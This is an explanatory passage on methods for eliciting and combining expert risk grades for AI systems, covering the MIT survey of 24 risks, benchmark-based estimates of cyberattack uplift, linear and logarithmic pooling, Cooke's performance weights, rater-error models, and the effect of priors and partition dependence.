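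Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each of the five severity grades, because a single grade would have hidden the experts' uncertainty and the differences in what they thought possible. Asking for probabilities also avoids confusion between the most likely grade, the median and the worst plausible one. The method is less suitable for very small probabilities, because an expert who spreads 100 points in whole numbers has to report a 1 in 1,000 chance as either zero or 1%, which is ten times too high.

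The organisers can also ask experts to estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of chatbots that will leak data, and then use the cut-points to convert the estimates into grades. The experts then don't need to interpret the rubric. If a regulator later moves the cut-point for "low" from 1% to 0.5%, the organisers can regrade the old answers without another survey. They couldn't do this if an expert had only answered "low", because that could have meant 0.2% or 0.9%.

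This approach works only when there is something to count or measure. Experts can estimate deaths, dollars and probabilities, but there is no agreed unit for damage to democratic norms, one of the ten areas in the MIT rubric. A best guess alone also hides uncertainty. If an expert's best guess is 0.9% and the cut-point is 1%, the grade is "low" even if the expert thinks the true figure has a 40% chance of being above 1%. IDEA's range and confidence level show this doubt.

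When a harm has a natural unit, a number with a range is the most useful answer. A probability for each grade is better when a scale has to cover both measurable and unmeasurable harms. A single grade is good enough for a first sorting of many cases, provided someone reviews those near a cut-point.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues combined the Delphi method with probabilities over grades. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. According to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary of the study, the panel included university professors, policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk in large companies.

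The first round took place in September 2025. In October, the experts received charts of the first-round answers, along with each other's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could change their own answers. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all three rounds. To save the experts time, the survey filled in their earlier answers. This may also have made the answers more stable, since leaving a number takes less effort than reconsidering it.

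Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They spread their 100 points twice, once under business as usual and once under "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
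|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system with goals of its own. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead of rivals. The average severities are almost the same, even though the chances of catastrophe differ considerably. The intervals show how much the averages might vary with another sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that the exact order of the five risks means little. They also do not show whether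 such experts are right.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. But the experts still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Their comments may explain why some of these estimates stayed high. One expert argued that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so power tends to concentrate further, and technical safeguards alone would struggle to reverse this.

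Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario brief because a more specific one, such as spending a given percentage of national income, might have anchored the answers to a figure whose practical meaning even experts would not know. But the brief wording left each expert to imagine a set of policies. Two experts who agreed about how well each policy would work could therefore give different answers if one pictured strict licensing and the other pictured voluntary guidelines.

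In their single grades, the experts rated users of AI and other affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, but gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security especially vulnerable. No risk stood out among the experts' top three concerns. Only 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

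Experts seemed to agree much more about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the definition of consensus, which required more than 60% of experts to choose the median grade and at least 90% to be within one grade of it. If the median is the top grade, at least half of the experts must have chosen it, so the panel is already close to 60%. A middle grade can be the median even if hardly anyone chose it, for example when 45% of the panel is one grade below it and 45% one grade above.

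The researchers acknowledge that their panel may be too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, and earlier studies found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 experts the team invited directly or on a participant's recommendation, only 163 (20%) completed the survey.

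Self-selection could distort the survey's average. Suppose half of all experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and half at 25%, so the average opinion is 15%. If the more worried half is twice as likely to respond, the survey's average will be about 18%. An error of this size is modest, but it could move a risk from just below the study's 10% reference level to just above it.

Asking people to rate only their own areas has a similar drawback, as the authors also acknowledge. Specialists know more about a risk, but they may have chosen to work on it because it alarmed them. Because different people rate each risk, comparing two risks also partly means comparing two groups of people. More rounds would not solve either problem, because the feedback comes from the same people.

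### Estimating a probability from a benchmark

Murray and colleagues asked for numbers instead of grades. They wanted to convert an AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, into an estimate of real risk. They chose one step in a criminal group's attack on a large American company, in which the group has already deceived staff with targeted emails and must now develop and deploy malware. They gave the experts a baseline from another study, in which professional forecasters had estimated that a group without an AI model would succeed 25% of the time.

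The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The researchers chose five, which had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest one their AI model could solve.

The experts met online for two hours and followed the IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read it and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their estimates. The researchers split the experts into two groups because larger groups tend not to make full use of everyone's views. They put people from the same organisation in different groups.

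Of the 20 experts invited to the panel, 11 accepted, two of whom couldn't attend, and two more left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded responses from two who had misunderstood the question. The published table has estimates from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the other three. The results below are averages of the final estimates in that table.

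| Human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The paper's summary puts the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve essentially the whole benchmark. But all five final estimates for the hardest puzzle fall outside the 40% to 65% range, with two experts at 38%, two at 70% and one at 75%. A range around the average can therefore exclude every expert's estimate.

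The groups differed because they disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that each puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well for such work. More exact scores for the models would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest measuring the help directly, by comparing how people perform with and without an AI model.

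Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the two groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, Group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60% and its second estimates from 55% to 60%, while Group B's stayed close to 33%. The difference between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25, so at least one group's final average must be more than 12 points from the true probability. If the researchers had used only one group, its members' close agreement would have looked reassuring.

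Discussion did help one expert, who first gave 75% for the easiest puzzle, when everyone else gave between 25% and 35%, and then revised this to 30%. The researchers note that some people interpreted the early questions differently, so the discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding.

The study also shows how a questionnaire's design can influence the answers. Because the puzzles became steadily harder, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The 25% baseline may also have influenced estimates, since some experts gave figures as close to it as 25.1% and 25.5%. Those experts may have meant that the model would hardly help, but only a second panel without the baseline could show how much it affected the answers.

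If the organisers turned these numbers into grades with a cut-point at 50%, a model able to solve the hardest puzzle would be "high" risk for Group A and one grade lower for Group B. The combined average of 58% would also be "high", but a reader who saw only that grade would not know that two of the five experts disagreed.

### From one step to a whole attack

The methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 corrects several of these weaknesses. Participants in the earlier workshop had asked whether the model could solve a puzzle once or consistently. The new question specifies that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten, also solves the easier tasks, and usually fails on harder ones. Experts give a range and a confidence level as well as a best guess. They also have far more time, because they complete both rounds on their own schedule. Before they start,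 they receive advice on forecasting and do simple exercises in estimating probabilities. During the discussion, superforecasters question their reasoning.

The methodology also extends from single steps to the whole attack, for which experts estimate how many groups would attempt it, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would cause. Suppose they expect 20 groups to make five attempts each, with a 4% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.04 × $1 million, or $4 million a year, which is "substantial" on the MIT rubric. If another expert agrees on the 4% but gives figures five times as high for the other three quantities, the total is 125 times as high, or $500 million a year, which is "severe".

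In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates about one type of attack, with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The researchers advise against using their exact results for decisions yet.

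The methodology usually divides the chance of success into the chances of completing each step as well. If an attacker has to complete three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, the chance of completing them all is 4%. Each step is easier to judge than the whole attack, and the estimates show which step is most likely to stop the attacker. But small errors multiply, so if each probability is too high by a quarter, the result is 7.8%, almost double the correct figure. Murray and colleagues add that a detailed list of steps can omit routes that experts would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, in which case the combined estimate doesn't describe a coherent attack.

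For the baseline without AI, the researchers rely on past cases and other data and ask an outside expert to review the figures. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities he was sent, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was not simply accepting the figures, though a test of one person cannot show how reliably other reviewers would spot errors.

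Assessing a single type of attack can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried simulating experts with language models. The estimates describe the experts' uncertainty about the average damage, not the full range of possible losses. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the total risk when a few rare, enormous losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

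## How are several experts' judgements combined into one grade?

Suppose seven experts grade an AI system from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and their grades are 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5. The organisers could defend calling the system minor (2), substantial (3) or catastrophic (5), depending on how they combine the grades. If each expert had instead given a probability for every grade, the organisers would have more information, but they would still have to choose a formula and decide whether to give some experts more weight.

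### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the most common grade. Here 2 and 5 tie, with three experts each. The mode depends only on how many experts gave each grade, so it doesn't account for 3 being closer to 2 than 5 is.

The median is the middle grade when the grades are put in order. Here it is 3, which only one expert chose. Taking the median requires only that the grades have an order, so the steps between them can be any size.

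The mean is the sum of the grades divided by the number of experts, which here is 24 ÷ 7 = 3.43. Changing one expert's grade from 4 to 5 raises the mean as much as changing it from 1 to 2, so anyone who uses the mean is treating those two steps as equal.

The median is usually the best single grade for an ordinal scale, but it can be unstable when a panel is divided. If the expert who chose 3 had chosen 5, the median would have risen from 3 to 5, while the mean would only have risen to 3.71. If that expert had not taken part, the two middle grades would have been 2 and 5, and the organisers would have needed a rule for choosing between them. They should set this rule before they see the answers. No single grade can show that this panel has two camps, and "substantial" is particularly misleading because six of the seven experts chose a different grade.

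### How the numbering changes a mean

Like expected severity, the mean of several experts' grades depends on how the grades are numbered. The table below shows two panels of three experts under two numberings. The first numbering rises in equal steps, and the second doubles from each grade to the next.

| Panel | Grades | Mean with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
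| B | 1, 2, 5 | 2.67 | 6.33 |

Switching from the first numbering to the second moves panel B's risk above panel A's. Some steps in the MIT rubric are far steeper than a doubling, so doubling is not an extreme choice.

Sometimes the numbering makes no difference to the ranking. If two panels are the same size, you can check this by listing each panel's grades from lowest to highest and comparing them in pairs. If one panel's grade is at least as high in every pair, its mean can never be lower, whatever numbers the grades are given. A panel with grades of 2, 3 and 5 would therefore always rank above panel B. Panel A does not pass this test against panel B, because its highest grade is 3 and panel B's is 5.

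### Pooling probabilities

If the experts have given a probability for every grade, the organisers can combine the whole distributions. The simplest method is the linear pool, a weighted average:

P(g) = w₁p₁(g) + w₂p₂(g) + … + wₙpₙ(g)

Here p₁(g) is the first expert's probability for grade g, w₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, each of the n experts gets a weight of 1/n. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' distributions in this way.

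The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, using the weights as exponents:

P(g) = p₁(g)^w₁ × p₂(g)^w₂ × … × pₙ(g)^wₙ ÷ Z

Z is the sum of these products over all the grades, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100%. With two equally weighted experts, the product for each grade is √(p × q), where p and q are the probabilities the two experts gave that grade.

| Grade | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
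|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 19% |
| Minor | 30% | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| Substantial | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Severe | 9% | 29% | 19% | 22% |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 36% | 18.5% | 8% |

For "catastrophic", the linear pool averages 1% and 36% to get 18.5%. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of 0.01 × 0.36, which is 0.06, and divides it by 0.736, the sum of the corresponding square roots for all five grades, to get about 8%. A study that highlights every risk with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would highlight this one under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool. The median grade is "substantial" under both pools.

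The logarithmic pool tends to concentrate probability where the experts agree (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Its supporters also value it for being "externally Bayesian", which means that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before their answers are combined or the organisers update the combined answer afterwards. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a system is high-risk and another gives 50%. A test result then arrives that is three times as probable for a high-risk system. If the experts update first, they move to 25% and 75%, and the linear and logarithmic pools both give 50%. If the organisers pool first and then update, the logarithmic pool still gives 50%, but the linear pool gives 56%.

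A logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities, so if one expert gives "catastrophic" a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the others think. This would be a serious problem for surveys that collect whole-number percentages, because experts may round very small probabilities down to zero. The organisers could replace zeros with a small number, but the result would then depend on the number they chose.

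The linear pool has the opposite weakness with rare events, because the highest estimates dominate it. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, the linear pool gives about 5%, and it would still give about 5% if the second expert had said 1 in a million. The logarithmic pool would fall from about 1% to 0.03%. For a first assessment of catastrophic risks, the linear pool seems safer because it keeps a minority's warning visible, but readers should not mistake its result for a consensus.

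When experts estimate a quantity, the organisers should pool their probability distributions before converting the result into a grade. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, or 1.8%. The average of the experts' medians was 533, or 4.7%, whereas the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. With a cut-point at 3%, the two methods would have led to different grades. Over 570 predictions, the average of the medians typically had an error 1.46 times as large as that of the median of the equally weighted pool.

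Averaging the endpoints of the experts' ranges can be even worse. In an example from the same paper, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

### Performance weights

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions (questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn). For each seed question, an expert usually gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the seed questions.

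The organisers count how many true answers actually fall in each interval and calculate

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the expected share of answers in interval k and sₖ is the observed share. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a T at least this large, which the organisers read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off gets no weight. In the usual version, the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions.

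The table shows two invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions. The information scores are also invented.

| | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on average | 1, 9, 9, 1 | | | |
| Expert 1 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Expert 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.5 | Under 0.1% |

Expert 2 was overconfident, since half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The narrower ranges tripled the information score, but not enough to offset the overconfidence. Colson and Cooke note that accuracy scores commonly vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores vary much less. Performance weighting can therefore give one expert nearly all the weight. If these were the two experts in the pooling example, it would lower the linear pool's chance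 of catastrophe from 18.5% to about 1%.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to doubt this result. The comparison scored performance by multiplying accuracy by information, which is also how the weights are calculated, and it tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

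A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and check the result on the others. Robert Clemen, the first researcher to do this, left out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same method on more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 but no significant difference in 40.

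Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert appears to have done four times as well, and the pool moves to 68% for heads. The tester then checks this pool against the missing tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool always gives the missing result only 32%. The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics' concern, because weights that change this much after one answer are not very dependable.

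Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 studies would be about 2 in 10 million.

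Whether performance weights beat equal weights depends on how much one values narrow ranges. Equal weights were more accurate in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43, but performance weights scored better overall because their distributions were more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, and for many engineering questions it probably is. A panel on catastrophic AI risk might reasonably prefer the wider distribution that equal weights produce, since it may include the outcomes that matter most.

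Some evidence for performance weights doesn't rely on Cooke's scoring formula. An analysis by Eggstaff and others, cited by Colson and Cooke, produced 75 million test predictions from older studies, and the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth in 74% of them. The predictions reuse the same studies many times, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If good performance were only luck, experts should have differed about as much in the real panels as in the shuffled ones. They differed much more in the real panels, so some experts do seem to be consistently better than others.

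It is less certain that a short test can identify the better experts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argue that 10 seed questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed had 7 to 17 seed questions.

Seed questions can also be related to one another, but the usual accuracy score treats them as independent, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Suppose all 20 questions concern the growth of AI companies in one year, and an unexpected boom pushes every answer above the experts' medians. An expert with well-judged ranges would look wrong 20 times because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5%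 of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though conclusions about individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence between questions.

Performance weights are most useful when the experts differ a lot in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a test with language models in place of human experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones. Cooke and colleagues also found that performance weights had a larger advantage in studies whose best expert had a high accuracy score.

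Organisers of an AI risk panel could reasonably use performance weights for privacy breaches or small financial losses, where they can ask seed questions close to the subject. They can't do this for catastrophes, so equal weights are the better default there, and they can report a performance-weighted result alongside the equally weighted one.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Seed questions require known answers. Other methods treat the true grade as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among raters. The Dawid–Skene model, for example, gives each rater an error table that lists, for every possible true grade, the probability that the rater will give each grade.

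In an invented example with two grades, experts 1 and 2 are lenient, and expert 3 is more accurate.

| | Says "low" when the true grade is low | Says "low" when the true grade is high |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 95% | 50% |
| Expert 3 | 95% | 10% |

Suppose experts 1 and 2 rate a system "low" and expert 3 rates it "high". The probability of these ratings is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 if the true grade is low, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 if it is high. If both grades were equally likely beforehand, the system has an 83% chance of being high-risk, although a majority vote would grade it "low".

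Nobody knows the error tables in advance, so a computer first gives every case a provisional grade, for example by majority vote, and uses these grades to estimate each rater's table. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true grade for every case, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

This works best when the same people rate many cases. With five grades, each rater's error table contains 20 independent numbers, too many to estimate reliably when each rater grades only 24 risks, once each. The basic model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most of a panel shares the same wrong belief, the calculation will treat that belief as the truth and the dissenters as inaccurate. The model also ignores the order of the grades, so it has to learn from the data that people confuse "severe" with "catastrophic" more often than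 with "negligible".

### The ordered probit model

The ordered probit model does use the order. It assumes that each rater has an impression of the risk somewhere on a continuous line, and that cut-points divide the line into grades. The impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the panel's underlying average. The probability of grade k is

P(k) = Φ((cₖ − μ) ÷ σ) − Φ((cₖ₋₁ − μ) ÷ σ)

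where μ is the average impression, σ is the spread, and cₖ₋₁ and cₖ are the cut-points on either side of the grade. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the lowest grade, the second term is 0, and for the highest grade, the first term is 1. The cut-points don't have to be evenly spaced, because the analyst estimates them from the ratings.

The model can also include rater leniency, a rater's stable tendency to give lower risk grades than other raters give the same cases. The table uses cut-points at −1, 0, 1 and 2, a spread of 1 and a risk at 0.5. The lenient rater's impressions are one unit below average.

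| Grade | Average rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 7% | 31% |
| Minor | 24% | 38% |
| Substantial | 38% | 24% |
| Severe | 24% | 6% |
| Catastrophic | 7% | Under 1% |

A grade of "severe" from the lenient rater is therefore stronger evidence of a high risk than the same grade from an average rater, and the model adjusts for this. It needs only one leniency figure per rater rather than 20, so it can work with fewer cases. But it only compares raters with one another, so it cannot detect from the ratings alone that the whole panel is equally lenient. The model also fits poorly when a panel splits into two camps, like the seven experts at the start, because a bell curve has only one peak.

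### What can go wrong with means

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined what happens when researchers treat ordinal grades as equally spaced numbers. They surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and found that every article that analysed ordinal data did this.

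They showed that this can create a false difference between groups, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. A reversal can happen even if the steps between grades are equal. Suppose the cut-points are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and two panels grade two different risks.

| | Average impression | Spread of impressions | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Second risk | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

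The first panel considers its risk worse on average, but its mean grade is lower because its members disagree widely and the scale stops at 5. An impression of 8 counts as only 5 while an impression of 2 still counts as 2, so the low impressions pull the mean down more than the high ones can raise it.

Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal ratings does not solve the problem, so adding more questions to a survey would not fix it. They recommend ordered probit or similar models, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. A small panel may provide too little data to fit such a model. A table of how many experts chose each grade requires no assumptions about the steps between grades and would show the wide disagreement about the first risk.

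### Equal means in the MIT study

In Saeri and colleagues' results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49 out of 5, which hides their different chances of catastrophe. The table gives one invented pair of distributions that would produce the published figures.

| Grade | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 6% | 4% |
| Minor | 14% | 11% |
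| Substantial | 26.5% | 33.6% |
| Severe | 32% | 34.8% |
| Catastrophic | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mean, numbered 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Mean, numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 7.40 | 7.04 |

In this example, competitive dynamics has a smaller chance of catastrophe but also a smaller chance of mild harm, and these differences cancel out in the mean. They cancel exactly only because the grades are numbered 1 to 5. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes would care about the difference in risk, but it can't be seen from the mean.

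That difference could be due to chance, however. Its 95% interval is roughly −2 to 12 percentage points, assuming the groups that rated the two risks were independent samples. False information is a clearer example. Its mean of 3.44 is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 12.8%, almost 9 points lower. The 95% interval for that gap is about 2 to 15 points, so chance is a less likely explanation. Both intervals are approximate because some experts may have rated more than one of these risks.

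Even the pooled chance of catastrophe doesn't show whether the experts agree. A linear pool gives 20% if every expert says 20%, and also if a fifth of them are certain of a catastrophe and the rest rule it out. In the first case the experts agree that the outcome is uncertain, but in the second it would be urgent to find out why they disagree. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and disagreed most about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems, where there are few past cases to guide them.

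### What to publish beside the grade

When experts give single grades, the organisers can publish the full count in one line, for example "Substantial (median of seven experts: three minor, one substantial, three catastrophic)". When experts give probabilities, readers need the pooled probability of every grade and a measure of how much the experts differed on the top grade, such as the range containing the middle half of their answers, along with the highest and lowest. If different people rated different risks, the organisers should list the number of experts beside each risk.

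The organisers should also state exactly how they combined the answers, including the numbers they assigned to grades to calculate any mean, the type of pool, the treatment of zeros and the weights. If they used performance weights or a statistical model, they should also show the equal-weight result or the raw grades, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changed. Small details can affect the result. For example, Saeri and colleagues give the threshold for consensus as 60% in their main text but 50% in their supplement, so an item on which 55% chose the median could count as consensus under the supplement's threshold but not the main text's. All their data are public, so readers can apply either threshold.

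## How do prior distributions over the grades change the result?

A count such as "three minor, one substantial, three catastrophic" records a panel's opinions, but the system's likely risk also depends on how common each grade is among systems in general. Even a careful rater sometimes calls a safe system dangerous, so if safe systems are far more numerous, many of the alarms will be false. A prior distribution accounts for this by giving the probability of each grade before the ratings are considered. If the organisers don't choose a prior, the raters use their own, which the layout of the scale can influence.

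### Updating on a rating

Suppose that 80% of AI systems of a certain kind are truly low-risk, 15% are medium and 5% are high. A rater says "high" for 5% of the low-risk systems, 25% of the medium ones and 80% of the high ones. Her rating percentages would come from an error table like those in the Dawid–Skene model. She now rates a new system "high".

| True grade | Prior | Chance that she says "high" | Product | Probability after her rating |
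|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0400 | 34% |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 32% |
| High | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 34% |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three (0.1175) gives the last column. This way of updating is called Bayes' rule. In whole numbers, 1,600 of 2,000 such systems are low-risk, and she rates 80 of those "high". She also gives that rating to 75 of the 300 medium-risk systems and 80 of the 100 high-risk ones. Of these 235 "high" ratings, 80 (34%) are correct.

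With equal priors of one third each, the same rating would imply a 73% probability that the system is high-risk. Using equal priors means assuming that a third of all systems are high-risk, which is not a neutral assumption. Anyone who used them for all 235 ratings would expect about 171 high-risk systems, more than twice the actual number.

If a second rater with the same error rates independently says "high", the probability rises from 34% to 74%. But if the second rater repeats the first one's answer, it stays at 34%, because the second rating would have been "high" whatever the truth was. Real panels often fall in between. If the second rater copies half the time and judges independently the other half, two "high" ratings give 45%. Experts who have read the same papers can produce a similar effect without copying anyone.

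The organisers also need to know whether the experts have already allowed for the prior. Suppose the first rater applies the prior herself and reports probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. If the organisers multiply her answer by the same prior probabilities again, the probability of "high" falls back to 5%, as if she had given no rating. Organisers who collect probabilities should therefore tell the experts which prior to use, or ask them to judge only how strongly the evidence favours each grade.

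### A lean towards equal shares

When people divide probability among several categories, they tend to spread it too evenly. An equal share among k categories is 1/k, so their answers depend partly on how many categories the organisers offer. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little to reflect what they know.

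In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that other explanations, such as that naming a category brings it to mind or that people guess what the questioner wants to hear, could not fully account for the results.

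*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief. A simple version is

reported probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ ÷ k

where λ is the strength of the lean, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person ignores the evidence). If an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance and λ is 0.15, she reports 4.7% on a scale with five grades and 3.2% on a scale with ten. A yes-or-no question, which has only two categories, would raise her answer to 9.2%.

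Adding grades doesn't always lower the reported probability of a catastrophe. If the organisers split the catastrophic grade in two, making six grades in all, the expert reports a total of 6.7% for the two catastrophic grades. Adding detail at the top of a scale, where the policy interest lies, may therefore raise the probabilities reported there.

The best available figures for the size of the effect come from Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The 603 American participants saw questions worded in one of two ways. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so an equal split gives Sunday 50%. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities,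 so an equal split gives Sunday 14%.

The table shows the average answers. The last column gives the λ that would produce the difference between them, calculated from the formula above.

| Event | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 32% or 27% | 0.15 |
| One of seven teams wins a league | 50% or 14% | 28% or 25% | 0.08 |
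| One of 30 shares rises the most | 50% or 3% | 20% or 18% | 0.04 |
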